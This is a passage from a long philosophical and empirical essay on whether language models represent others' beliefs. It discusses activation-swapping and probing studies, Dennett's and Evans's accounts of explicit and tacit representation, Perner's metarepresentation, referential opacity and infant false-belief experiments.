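Eighty successes in 80 randomly chosen pairs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate above about 96%, but only for stories built from the same templates. The two other models gave similar results. On BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories that includes false beliefs, the layer ranges in Llama-3-70B were similar, but the markers were in different subspaces. Prakash and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. When they added a third character, container and drink, none of the three models consistently handled the visibility statements.

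### Probing and steering in other studies

Earlier work had made a less specific case that models use their inner states. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, trained linear probes on Mistral-7B-Instruct's attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within a layer. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), the probes could separately read off the protagonist's belief and the facts as the reader knows them. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) traces this separation to a value slot and a router.

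Zhu and colleagues then shifted the activations along the directions that the probes had found. This changed the models' performance on theory-of-mind tasks, even tasks not used to train the probes, so the directions make some difference to the answers. But a shift can raise or lower a score for many reasons, and it doesn't give a prediction as precise as "beer".

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, probed models of different sizes and training histories under varied prompts. They added control tasks, which typically give the inputs arbitrary labels. If a probe learns those labels just as well, it could have learned the real task by itself, so its success reveals little about the network. Larger and fine-tuned models represented others' beliefs better, and editing the activations could correct wrong answers. However, the representations were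 brittle and changed with the wording of the prompt. Van Duijn and colleagues add that the reader's own perspective was fairly stable, while the representation of other people's beliefs was not.

If a probe fails after a harmless rewording, either the model no longer computes the belief or it now represents the belief in a different subspace. The BigToM result makes the second explanation plausible.

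In *CoSToM*, Li, Shi and Deng (2026) read a model's activations with a much more powerful tool than a probe. They ran one copy of the model on a negotiation over food, water and firewood, inserted its activations from a single layer into a second copy, and asked the second copy what each negotiator wanted, believed or intended. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the second copy identified the first negotiator's desires 40.8% of the time from layer 2 and 2.4% from layer 24. Li and colleagues conclude that the early layers hold most of the information about mental states.

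It seems at least as likely that the second copy received the dialogue and worked out the desires itself. It is a complete language model, and vectors in the first few layers reflect little more than the words of the dialogue. Activations from layer 0, where the network has barely begun processing, scored 37.4%, almost as high as those from layer 2.

Li and colleagues next trained small sets of additional weights in the early layers so that the second copy's answers would be correct. The score from layer 24 rose from 2.4% to 51.5%. They also had the second copy write the next line of the negotiation from the improved activations. On a scale from 0 to 1, human judges rated its grasp of the negotiators' mental states at 0.485, compared with 0.165 for the unmodified model. Changing the activations therefore changed the model's behaviour. But the training had supplied the correct mental states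 as targets, so the gain does not show that the original model used such states when it answered.

Van Duijn and colleagues rate the causal evidence on theory of mind in language models as "sparse", which seems fair.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, raise a serious problem for the whole method. Before a swap, researchers often transform the activations with a function called an alignment map, which is meant to give each variable of the algorithm its own place. Most studies allow only linear maps, which amounts to looking for subspaces. The method's definition doesn't require linear maps, and Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function.

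If the map between them can be complicated enough, any algorithm for a task provably fits any network that solves the task, under fairly mild assumptions. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that each layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output. The map can then work out from the activations which story the network is processing, compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and write in activations that produce this answer. Because the map does this computation itself, a perfect score isn't evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

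Their experiments produced such maps in practice. In one task, Pythia language models with between 31 and 410 million weights had to complete a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right answer is "Juana". With flexible non-linear maps, the IIA reached 100% even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues computed these scores on pairs they had not used to train the maps, so testing on new pairs of the same kind is not a sufficient safeguard.

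This objection largely doesn't apply to the lookback results. In the main experiments, Prakash and colleagues replaced whole vectors, without a learned map that could have produced the effect itself. To narrow the effect to subspaces, they used 80 pairs to select among fixed linear directions and checked the selection on 80 others.

There is evidence that networks encode some things non-linearly, so failing to find a state with a linear map does not show that the network lacks it. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Researchers can still choose the type of map before they see any results, and run the same search on an untrained network, where it should fail. They can also test the map on different kinds of stories, and check unusual predictions of the algorithm, such as an answer that neither run gave.

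### Whether the content makes the difference

If swapping one internal state for another changes a system's answer, that shows the state helps produce the answer. Representationalists also want it to do so because of what it represents. The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the example of a soprano whose singing shatters a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass would have shattered whatever they had meant. Everything a network does follows from arithmetic on its activations, so what they represent might also make no difference to its answers.

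The pointer experiment gives some reason to think otherwise. One could predict every output from the copied numbers and the network's weights, but that would not show why the same kind of copy gives "beer" in one story and "water" in another. Explaining that requires mentioning that the numbers correspond to the first drink in whatever story the network is processing. By contrast, the meaning of the soprano's words does not help explain why the glass broke.

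A state can still help produce the answer because it tracks one thing, while only correlating with another. In the CausalToM stories, each container holds whatever its character put in it, so whenever the right answer is a drink, that drink is actually in the container. A state that meant "the drink Bob poured into the bottle" would have passed the same tests as one that meant "the drink Bob believes is in the bottle". Swapping states can distinguish these two meanings only if the stories include cases where the drink Bob poured is not the one he believes is there.

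## Whether the belief must be spelled out inside the system: explicit, implicit and tacit representation

An interchange intervention can only work on a separate part of a network's activations. But a system might have the information that Anna believes the cup is blue without storing it separately. It might store only that she saw a blue cup and left before Ben started painting, and work out her belief if someone asks. Or training might just have made it answer questions about people based on what they last saw. Representationalists disagree about whether either system represents Anna's belief.

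### Dennett's three styles

Most of this discussion uses distinctions that Dennett drew in *Styles of Mental Representation* (1983). He thought that information can be in a system in three ways:

- *Explicitly*, if the system contains a physical item with that content, such as a sentence in a file, and some mechanism that can read it.
- *Implicitly*, if the information follows logically from what the system represents explicitly.
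- *Tacitly*, if the way the system works gives it the corresponding ability without any such item.

One of Dennett's examples is a pocket calculator, which gives the right answer to any sum that fits on its display even though "2 + 2 = 4" is not written anywhere inside it. He thought that explicit items always depend on tacit abilities, because something has to read them. If that reader also needed written instructions, it would need another reader for those, and so on without end.

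A system that stores the equivalent of "Anna believes that the cup is blue" represents her belief explicitly. In Dennett's sense, a system represents the belief implicitly if the information it stores explicitly logically implies it. Suppose the system stores that Anna saw the cup when it was blue, left the room and has not come back. These facts do not imply that she believes it is blue, since she might have forgotten, or guessed what Ben was planning. The conclusion follows only if the system also stores a generalisation such as "people go on believing what they last saw unless something changes their minds", and the information that nothing has changed hers. If the generalisation is only built into how the system processes information, the system can produce the attribution on request but does not represent it implicitly.

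The definition is also so broad that a computer storing Euclid's axioms implicitly represents every theorem that follows from them, including theorems nobody has proved. Yet representationalists need something like implicit belief, because nearly everyone believes that teacups weigh less than houses, though few people have ever thought about it. Field suggested that people believe, in a derivative sense, the obvious consequences of what they have stored. This leaves open which consequences are obvious.

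### The chess program that wanted its queen out

In an earlier essay, Dennett described a chess program's designer complaining that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board, but the program contained nothing that meant "I should get my queen out early". Cummins (1986) quotes the story in *Inexplicit Information* and asks where the information could be. He sets aside as uninteresting the possibility that the program constructs the goal of moving its queen while running. The other possibilities all have counterparts in a system that answers questions about Anna.

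A system can carry information implicitly through the order in which it does things. Cummins imagines a fault-finding program that checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When it reaches the capacitors, it has the information that the power is fine, although no item in its memory records this. Similarly, a story-reading program might reach a certain step only if a character was away when an object changed. Reaching that step would carry the information that she missed the change.

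Some of the information may also lie in the environment. Directions such as "Two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon" determine where Cummins lives only together with the actual streets and parked cars. In the chess case, a poor plan for controlling the centre might let good opponents draw the queen out. Information about Sally's belief could likewise lie partly in how people write false-belief stories. They usually start with where Sally put the marble, so a system that answered every false-belief question with the first place mentioned in the story would do well on Sally-Anne.

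For neural networks, the most important case is a rule that the system follows. Suppose the chess program's code did contain the instruction to deploy the queen early. Cummins denies that the program would then believe that it should do so, because it would execute the rule without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. The program does represent the positions of the pieces, and it can reason from those representations. For Cummins, a state counts as knowledge or belief only if it can serve as a premise in reasoning and be assessed against evidence. By this standard, a network whose weights make it treat people as believing what they last saw does not thereby believe anything about people in general. Cummins still thinks such rules explain a great deal, because without them nothing that a system knows would affect its behaviour.

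Fodor accepted much of this in his 1987 book. He allowed that the rules of thought may be merely built in, but insisted that the states they operate on must be explicit. On his view, a network could apply a theory of mind without representing that theory, as long as it has an explicit state representing Anna's belief when it does so.

### Kirsh on how cheaply a system can use information

In *When Is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh argued that how explicit information is depends on how quickly a system can get at it and use it, and that the usual picture of words on a page is misleading. Ideally, the time this takes does not grow with the amount of information stored. A shuffled list of a million names and numbers contains the same information as an alphabetical telephone book, but only the telephone book makes it easy to find Anna's number.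 Neither makes it easy to find the person who has a given number. Explicitness in this sense comes in degrees and depends on the question and on who is asking.

Kirsh's proposal helps to settle which consequences of stored information are obvious enough to count, namely those the system can reach with little computation. It also clarifies the purpose of linear probes. If a weighted sum of activations is enough to read off the colour that Anna has in mind, later layers can access it easily, since they begin by computing weighted sums themselves. If only a complicated non-linear map can extract the colour, the map may be computing much of the answer itself, as Sutter and colleagues showed for alignment maps.

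Transformers complicate the proposal. A transformer has the same number of layers for every question, so any question it can answer in a single pass takes the same number of steps. Taken literally, Kirsh's test might then imply that the text of the story already makes Anna's belief explicit. It seems better to ask how much processing remains at a given place in the network. Nearly all of it remains at the start of the first layer, but near the last layer the network may have little left to do except output the word.

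### Ten names and ten predicates

If a system does not store the rule it follows, it is hard to say which rule that is, since different sets of rules can produce the same answers. In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a solution for the rules that speakers of a language follow without being able to state them, and Martin Davies developed it. Wright's *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (1986) sets out Evans's example.

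A simple language could have ten names, such as one for John, and ten predicates, such as one for being bald. If each sentence combines one name with one predicate, there are 100 sentences. A theory could give their meanings with 100 rules, one for each sentence. Another could use 21 rules: ten for what the names refer to, ten for what the predicates apply to, and one that makes a sentence true if and only if its predicate applies to the named object. Both theories assign the same meanings to all the sentences, so a speaker's understanding of the sentences fits both equally well.

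Evans held that the two theories differ over what causes the speaker's understanding. The longer theory requires 100 states in the speaker, each responsible for one sentence. The shorter theory requires 20, one for each word. Understanding any sentence involves two of these states, and each state contributes to understanding ten sentences. The rule for combining words has no state of its own, presumably because it describes how the other 20 work together.

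The same reasoning applies to attributions. Suppose a network can handle any attribution that pairs one of ten people with one of ten contents, such as "the cup is blue" or "the door is locked". Told that Anna believes the cup is blue, it expects her to ask for the blue cup. It might have a separate state for each of the 100 pairs, or one state for each person and one for each content. Its answers alone could not show which. Damage, new learning and retraining could, because each would have different effects:

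| What the researcher does | With 100 separate states | With 20 shared states |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys one state | The network loses 1 attribution | It loses 10, such as everything about Anna |
| Teaches it one attribution about a new person, Dina | It can handle that attribution | It can handle all 10 about Dina |
| Retrains it to take "Anna" as a different woman in one attribution | That attribution changes | All 10 of Anna's change |

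If the researcher destroyed the states for both Anna and the blue cup, the network would lose 19 attributions, since one of them involves both. With 1,000 people and 1,000 contents, a network would also need only 2,000 shared states instead of a million separate ones. A system with shared states comes much closer to meeting Evans's generality constraint.

The method works for general rules too. Suppose a network wrongly treats characters who watch through a glass door as if they had seen nothing. A researcher could retrain it on stories in which Ben watches through the glass as someone paints a cup, then test it on stories in which Dina watches through the glass as someone moves a marble. If the correction carries over, a single state probably produces both kinds of answer, though the retraining could also have created that state.

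Evans did not think that such states were beliefs. He compared a person with a rat that has learned to avoid a poisonous food. The rat's "belief" shows only in avoiding the food. A person who believes the food is poisonous might keep her family from eating it, or eat a little each day to build up resistance. Wright extends the point to the rules of meaning, which serve only to produce judgments about what sentences mean, whatever else the speaker believes or wants. A rule in a network's weights about how people come to have beliefs is likely to be limited in the same way.

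### Is the test too easy to pass?

Wright also raises a difficulty that matters for representationalists. Damage might show that one state lies behind every sentence containing a certain name. Someone could report this by listing the meanings of the 100 sentences and adding that the ten with that name all depend on one physical state. The evidence gives no reason to describe that state as knowledge of what the name refers to. Similarly, an experiment that wiped out all ten attributions about Anna would show that they share a cause, but a further argument would be needed to show that this cause represents her.

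Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, worries that the test credits people with theories too easily. She imagines someone who predicts how other people's hearts will respond to climbing stairs by experimenting on a spare heart. The heart's size and the resilience of its muscle would each affect a whole group of predictions, so the predictions would change together just as if they came from a theory. On Evans and Davies's account, the owner of the spare heart would therefore tacitly know a theory of hearts. Similarly, a network could take only the part of the story that Anna witnessed and answer as if that were all there was to know. Its answers might form the pattern that Evans looked for, even though it contained no rule about belief.

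Davies gives a partial answer in *The Mental Simulation Debate* (1994). He holds that a mechanism embodies tacit knowledge of a rule when its causal role between states matches the rule's logical role between premises and conclusions. For a rule of psychology, both the input and output states must be about mental states. A mechanism that takes the system from "Anna saw that the cup was blue" to "Anna believes that the cup is blue" might therefore qualify, while one that takes it from "the cup is blue" to "blue" does not.

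Heal replies that anyone who keeps track of whose thoughts are in question must begin and end with representations of the other person's thoughts, even if the steps between are about cups. So the test is still easy to pass. But even if she is right, Davies's condition means that a rule counts as tacit knowledge of psychology only when it connects states about people's minds, so it cannot take the place of those states. A system that never has a state about Anna's mind therefore does not attribute a belief to her by following such a rule.

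### Ramsey, Stich and Garon

Evans's test assumes that a system has separate states which a researcher could damage one at a time. Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990) that some neural networks do not store information in separate states. They trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur", true or false. They then trained another network on the same statements plus one more, "Fish have eggs". Many weights differed between the two networks, and Ramsey, Stich and Garon could not point to any part of the second that stored the extra statement. Each statement depended on many weights, which also helped with other statements.

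They thought that everyday psychology requires something different. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Alice can have two reasons for going to her office and go because of only one of them. They concluded that if human memory works like their network, which they did not claim it does, people do not have beliefs as everyday psychology conceives them.

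Dennett and others replied that everyday psychology is not committed to separate stored states, which a representationalist can't easily accept. Others, including Andy Clark, replied that discrete states can appear when researchers describe the network at a higher level, for example by grouping similar patterns of activity in the hidden units. A network that judges "Dogs have fur" passes through a definite pattern, even if its weights contain no separate record of the statement. Ramsey, Stich and Garon had anticipated an appeal to such patterns and answered that a pattern disappears once the network moves on, whereas a person still knows where their keys are while asleep.

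That answer has less force against attributions in a story. The system need not keep track of Anna's belief about the cup for years, and in a transformer the activations from earlier words remain available while the network processes the text. Their argument is a stronger challenge to attributions learned in training. A language model may be able to generate the sentence "Ptolemy believed that the sun goes round the earth" from a prompt that includes nothing about him except his name. The information would then come from the weights, where it may not be stored as a separate item.

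Comparing two separately trained networks is a fairly weak test, because their weights could differ throughout even if each network had a part that mattered mostly for one statement. To find such a part, researchers would have to damage a single network and see which answers went wrong.

### Where a transformer could hold an attribution

While reading the story, a network might compute a pattern of activations with the content "Anna believes that the cup is blue" and keep it at some word position until a question arrives. If later layers read the pattern, it would be an explicit attribution in Dennett's sense. It would also satisfy Fodor's demand for an explicit state, though he would want to know whether it had the structure of a sentence. Cummins would also ask whether the network could reason from it and revise it. Kirsh would consider it more explicit the easier it was to read.

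A model that writes out its reasoning can store the attribution even more literally. It might write "Anna did not see Ben painting, so she still thinks the cup is blue", and then read that sentence the same way it reads the story. A researcher could edit the sentence to see whether the model's answer depends on it.

A network could instead store the information it needs and retrieve the value only when asked, as in the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues found. Before the question arrives, the attribution is at most implicit. Field's proposal would count it as an attribution if the missing steps were obvious enough, and Kirsh's would count it as nearly explicit if retrieval took little computation. Fodor could deny that the network has attributed anything yet, but accept that it does so once the question causes the right state to form. Requiring more than this would be unreasonable, since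 people who read about Anna for pleasure may not consider what she thinks until someone asks, and nobody concludes that they cannot attribute beliefs.

The last possibility is a rule in the weights that concerns people in general rather than Anna in particular, such as the one about what people last saw. Dennett would count it as a tacit representation of how belief works. Evans would too, if damage and learning showed the right pattern, though he would not call it a belief. Cummins would say that the network executes the rule but does not know it. Ramsey, Stich and Garon would ask whether anything in the weights corresponds to that rule in particular.

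### Damaging 0.001% of the weights

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the weights on which theory-of-mind answers depend most. For each weight i, they estimated how much a small change would increase the model's error on a set of theory-of-mind stories:

sensitivity(i) = (1/n) × Σₖ gₖᵢ²,

where gₖᵢ is the rate at which the error on story k changes as weight i changes, and n is the number of stories. They kept the most sensitive weights and dropped those that were also among the most sensitive for ordinary web text, in order to spare the model's general command of language. They then replaced each remaining weight with the average of the unselected weights in the same matrix. The damage affected as little as 0.001% of a model's weights, or about 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

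Wu and colleagues tested the damaged models on Kosinski's stories. Some resemble the Sally-Anne story, and others involve a mislabeled bag. Control versions make the character's belief true, for example by having her look inside the bag. Qwen2.5-7B's average score fell from 66.9% to 43.4%, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 61.7% to 49.0%. Random damage had no effect. Across the 14 models that use rotary position encoding, a common way of giving the attention mechanism information about how far apart words are, the mean score fell from about 57% to about 46%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's overall score barely changed. The score of Jamba-1.5-Mini, which does not use rotary encoding, rose slightly from 61.8% to 63.4%.

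These numbers probably exaggerate the effect, since Wu and colleagues tried up to 25 amounts of damage for each model and reported the one that lowered its theory-of-mind score most. The damage was also not specific to false beliefs. With mislabelled bags, Qwen2-7B's score fell from 87.5% to 52.5% on stories in which the character learns the true contents, but rose from 50% to 52.5% on the false-belief version. The damage raised the false-belief score for mislabelled bags in four of the 14 models.

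The damaged models were also worse at repeating a passage word for word, especially a long one, and most did worse on a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. Wu and colleagues trace this to the attention mechanism, where the damage was heaviest. The damage disturbed the signals about position, so some attention went to irrelevant words and punctuation marks. This fits the idea that models retrieve what a character believes from earlier in the text, because both retrieving and copying require attention to the right place. It does not suggest that the weights in question hold a rule about belief.

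In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) also report evidence that theory of mind is functionally integrated with pragmatic reasoning (working out what speakers mean beyond their literal words) rather than an isolated ability. They adapted techniques for locating the parts of a network involved in a given kind of task.

Evans's test would need more selective damage than Wu and colleagues produced. If the weights embody a rule about how people come to believe things, some change to them should spoil answers about beliefs involving new characters and objects, while leaving the model able to copy a passage and say where the objects really are. Selecting the weights to which the answers are most sensitive is an unpromising way to find such a change, because almost everything else a transformer does is likely to depend on many of those weights too.

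## The state must be about someone's belief and not only about the facts

The experiments on Llama-3-70B left open whether the state that Prakash and colleagues found is about Bob's belief or only about the drink he poured. Philosophers and psychologists have discussed how to tell the difference since 1978, at first in the case of a chimpanzee.

Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. They showed Sarah, an adult chimpanzee, videotapes of a person in difficulty, such as a man trying to get out of a locked cage. She then chose from photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as a key. Sarah usually chose correctly, and Premack and Woodruff took this as evidence that she understood what the person wanted.

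In *When is attribution of beliefs justified?*, a comment printed alongside the article, Pylyshyn (1978) required the animal to represent the representational relation itself, meaning the relation between someone's inner state and what that state is about. Sarah could have picked the key by representing the man, the cage and the key, without representing anything in the man's head as being about the cage.

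Dennett (1978), in *Beliefs about beliefs*, suggested looking at cases in which the other individual is wrong. In his example, a Punch and Judy show, Punch is about to throw a box over a cliff, thinking Judy is inside, and small children squeal with delight because they have seen her climb out. Two other commentators, Jonathan Bennett and Gilbert Harman, made similar suggestions, and Wimmer and Perner turned the idea into their test for children.

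Sperber's *Introduction* to a volume on metarepresentation observes that researchers have often treated the ability to attribute false beliefs as sufficient proof of a basic ability to metarepresent. Sperber uses "metarepresentation" for any representation of a representation, including the thought that John said it will rain. Pylyshyn has a stricter requirement, that the system must represent the belief as being about the world and possibly wrong about it.

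### One cup and several models of it

Perner made this demand the centre of a theory of child development in his 1991 book *Understanding the Representational Mind*. He distinguished three abilities, which the story of the cup can illustrate:

- *Keeping one model of the facts.* A baby sees a blue cup and later sees it red. The new information overwrites the old, so the baby can be wrong about the cup but cannot think about how it used to be.
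- *Keeping several models side by side.* A child of about two can also represent the cup as it was yesterday, the cup in Ben's game, where it is a hat, and the cup in a photograph. Labels such as "in the game" stop the child from confusing these with the facts.
- *Understanding a model as a representation.* An older child understands that Anna's belief is about the real cup, describes it as blue, and is therefore wrong.

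According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind*, Perner thought that children acquire this last ability at about four. In his view, three-year-olds have only a mixed concept of pretending and believing, which he called "prelief". They understand that someone can act as if a banana were a telephone, but do not distinguish a person who is playing from one who is mistaken. Paul Harris objects that three-year-olds readily use context to tell pretence from belief.

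Suppose Anna believes a red cup is blue, while Ben is pretending it is a hat. A system could link Anna to a model containing a blue cup and Ben to a model containing a hat, and answer simple questions about either of them, without representing that only Anna's model is supposed to describe the real cup. When they both look at the cup, Anna will be surprised and change her mind, but Ben can carry on with his game. An old photograph taken when the cup was blue would still show a blue cup, but it would not be mistaken, because it shows the cup as it was then.

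The question "What colour does Anna think the cup is?" does not test whether a system's state is about Anna's belief. The system only has to read the colour from the model labelled with Anna's name, much as it would from a model of a photograph. An even simpler method is to assume that anyone who missed a change will get it wrong. In a story with two containers, this is enough to predict that Sally will go to the basket.

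Perner thought that children who pass the standard test understand belief as representation. Without that understanding, he argued, a child could not see why Sally, who wants her actual marble, would look for it where it no longer is. This may be a good explanation of why three-year-olds fail, but the argument is weaker for a language model, which could learn from millions of stories to connect absent characters with outdated facts, whether or not it understood why the characters act on them.

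The word "understand" is hard to apply to a network. Perner used "metarepresentation" for a child's conscious grasp of what representations are, whereas Leslie used it for a data structure that the mind computes unconsciously. The sensible way to apply Perner's demand to a network is to test how it uses the state. For example, if researchers replaced "believes" with "pretends" in its activations, the network should stop predicting that Anna will be surprised.

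### Where Lois will look for Clark

Another way to strengthen the test is to use aspectuality, which means that what someone believes about a thing depends on how they think of it. Oedipus believed that he was marrying Jocasta, but he did not believe that he was marrying his mother, even though Jocasta was his mother.

*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) defines the corresponding feature of language, called referential opacity. Take a sentence with a gap, with the words l before the gap and r after it, and write ⟦e⟧ for what an expression refers to or, if it is a sentence, whether it is true. The context is referentially opaque if there are two expressions e₁ and e₂ that fit the gap such that

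⟦e₁⟧ = ⟦e₂⟧ but ⟦l e₁ r⟧ ≠ ⟦l e₂ r⟧.

"Superman" and "Clark Kent" refer to the same man, so "___ is a hero" is true with both names or false with both. But if Lois Lane does not know they are the same man, "Lois Lane believes ___ is a hero" can be true with one name and false with the other.

To get such cases right, a system must distinguish the man Lois's belief is about from how she thinks of him. These are two sides of the relation Pylyshyn wanted the chimpanzee to represent, which is why Perner and others treat aspectuality as a test of metarepresentation.

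Suppose Lois leaves Clark at his desk at noon. An hour later she sees Superman land on a roof across the street, where he stays. She does not know that he is Clark. If she now needs Clark, she will look for him at his desk, even though she has seen the same man on the roof. The table compares four ways a system might answer where she will look, along with some related questions.

| How the system answers | Where will Sally look for her marble? | Where will Lois look for Clark? | Where is Clark really? | Where would Lois look if she knew he was Superman? |
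|---|---|---|---|---|
| It uses only the facts | Box | Roof | Roof | Roof |
| It uses the place where someone last saw the thing or person | Basket | Roof | Roof | Roof |
| It does this but takes "Clark" and "Superman" for two men | Basket | Desk | Desk | Desk |
| It uses how someone thinks of the thing or person | Basket | Desk | Roof | Roof |

Three of the four methods pass the Sally-Anne test, but only one answers every question correctly. The last two questions are needed because a system that had never connected the names "Superman" and "Clark Kent" would be right about Lois by luck. A test for language models should also use newly invented characters, since the models have been trained on a great deal of text about Superman.

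Asking where Lois will go is also safer than asking what she believes, because belief reports can be ambiguous. Kamath and Bradford (2023), in *Does a neural model understand the de re / de dicto distinction?*, discuss the sentence "Lilo believes an alien is on the loose". It can mean that Lilo has a particular creature in mind, which happens to be an alien, or that she thinks some alien or other is loose. Similarly, Lois in one sense believes of Clark that he is a hero, because she believes it of Superman, who is Clark. A child who says she believes this may have understood her correctly.

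### Children and adults on aspectuality

*Mental files theory of mind* (Huemer, Perner and Leahy, 2017) describes a test with a die that also works as an eraser. Heinz sees the die but can't tell from looking that it is also an eraser, so he will not reach for it if he needs one. Children between four and six find this difficult to predict, although most of them pass the Sally-Anne test. According to *The Development of Understanding Opacity in Preschoolers*, six-year-olds do about as well on tasks of this kind as four-year-olds do on false-belief tasks.

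Psychologists disagree about the reason. Some think younger children lack the necessary concept. Others think they have it, but that the tasks demand more language skill and control of attention. The gap is a difficulty for Perner's account, because if four-year-olds really understand beliefs as representations, they should also understand that a belief represents its object in a particular way.

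Huemer and colleagues tried to explain the gap by giving 129 children, aged almost three to just over seven, four versions of the task. The children found out that the die was an eraser either before or after Heinz learned where it was, and Heinz either saw the die or heard where it was. The children had the usual trouble only when Heinz saw the die after they already knew that it was an eraser.

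This result fits the idea that people collect what they know about an object in a "mental file". To keep track of what Heinz believes, a child needs a file for him that includes "die" but not "eraser". This is apparently hard when Heinz is looking at an object the child already knows as both. If the children had lacked the concept altogether, changing the order of events should not have helped them.

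*Intensionality is more cognitively demanding than false belief in adults* reports that even adults found aspectuality harder than false belief in an experiment where they only had to read sentences. Adults certainly understand that someone can know Venus as the evening star and not as the morning star, so children's extra difficulty with aspectuality is weak evidence that they lack the concept.

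### Language models on aspectuality

*LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed* (2024) argues that language models cannot handle such cases because deep neural networks are "purely extensional", meaning sensitive only to what expressions refer to. One of its examples is "It will always be the case that ___ is 5". The sentence is true with "2 + 3" in the gap, but not with "number of UN countries with veto power", since that number could change.

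The argument does not seem to fit transformers. "Superman" and "Clark Kent" enter the network as different vectors, and nothing in its architecture replaces both with the man they name. If anything, the network has to learn that the two names refer to the same man. The experiments in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* give better grounds for doubt, since the models of 2022 did not represent referential opacity well, though those models are now very old.

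More recent tests are relevant to the question but don't settle it. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models multiple-choice questions on 46 tasks. In one task, inspired by the story of the blind men and the elephant, someone misjudges an object by relying on a single sense. This resembles aspectuality because the person knows the object only by, say, its sound. The models averaged about 50% with four options, compared with over 70% on questions about what a reader knows. The average includes weak models from 2023, such as Llama-2-7B, so it is weak evidence about the best ones.

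A stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, scored 96% on stories about people who hide their emotions but only 62% on a task about how seeing something leads to knowing it. Children master the second skill first. The low score is more surprising because GPT-5.1 had written most of the scenes, which people then checked. Tong and colleagues suggest that models imitate theory of mind by matching patterns in text. A multiple-choice score cannot show that, but a system that often misjudges what people know from what they have seen is unlikely to be reliable about Lois's beliefs.

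*CoMMET* (2026) adds a test of diverse beliefs. In the usual version for children, two people disagree and nobody has said who is right. Models often failed one of the test's questions, which *CoMMET* interprets as a failure to distinguish robustly between belief and reality. They also struggled to explain why a character was surprised. Explaining surprise is closer to what Perner had in mind than saying what the character thinks, because the explanation has to mention that the character was wrong.

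In *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025), a journalist describes a study in which models often failed to acknowledge that someone held a false belief. In a typical question, the user states a false belief and then asks whether they believe it. The right answer is "yes", even though the belief is false. The newer models recognised about 95% of false beliefs when a third person held them, but only about 63% when the user did. This difference suggests that the models could attribute false beliefs and that something else, perhaps training to correct people's errors, interfered when the user held the belief.

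### The evidence from infants

If infants attribute beliefs, then Perner's demand is probably too strong, because nobody supposes that a one-year-old has a theory of representation. Onishi and Baillargeon reported in 2005 that 15-month-olds look longer, a common sign of surprise, at someone who acts against her beliefs. In their experiment, an actor watched a slice of watermelon go into a green box. The slice then moved to a yellow box while she could not see. Infants looked longer when she reached into the yellow box than when she reached into the green one. When she had seen the slice move, the pattern reversed.

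Some experiments suggest that infants are sensitive to aspectuality. *Seeing the World From Others' Perspective* tested whether 14-month-olds understand that someone who knows only some of an object's features may mistake it for two objects. The infants searched a box longer when another person would have thought something was still inside, which might mean they took into account how she saw the object.

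Perner and Ted Ruffman replied to Onishi and Baillargeon that infants might be following a rule about behaviour, such as "people look for objects where they last saw them". Those who think infants attribute beliefs point out that this explanation may need a separate rule for each new experiment. Both sides claim to have the simpler explanation, so simplicity is unlikely to decide between them.

The experiments have since come into doubt. In 2018 Louisa Kulke and colleagues tried to replicate four well-known tasks that measure where people look as they anticipate what someone with a false belief will do. Only one replicated reliably, and its effect disappeared once they removed flaws in its design. Looking-time experiments like Onishi and Baillargeon's use a different measure, but attempts to repeat them have had mixed results too. This makes it risky to lower the requirement for adults or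 machines so that infants can meet it.

### Registration

Apperly and Butterfill (2009), in *Do humans have two systems to track beliefs and belief-like states?*, take the early evidence seriously without concluding that infants attribute beliefs. They describe two simpler relations between a person and an object, neither of which requires any psychological concepts to define:

- Someone *encounters* an object at a place if it is there and within a certain region around her, which roughly matches what she can perceive.
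- Someone *registers* an object at a place if she encountered it there and has not encountered it anywhere else since.

Registration, like belief, can be incorrect. Sally still registers her marble in the basket after it has moved to the box. A child who expects people to act on objects where they register them will predict that she goes to the basket, so keeping track of registration is enough to pass some false-belief tasks.

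Apperly and Butterfill think that infants may use a fast system of this kind, which adults keep alongside a slower and more flexible one. They draw an analogy with number. Fourteen-month-olds who see up to three objects go into a box search for the right number, but after seeing four go in, they tend to search only once. Adults who have no time to count can also enumerate only three or four objects precisely. The shared limit suggests that infants and adults use the same system, but researchers don't conclude from this that infants understand arithmetic.

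Reasoning about belief takes a lot of processing because almost anything could be relevant to it. In Apperly and Butterfill's example, a woman reaches for the salt because she sees white grains, believes that they are sugar and wants to sweeten her pie. Explaining her action requires finding a combination of perceptions, beliefs and desires that makes it reasonable. Tracking registration takes little processing because it leaves out most of these considerations.

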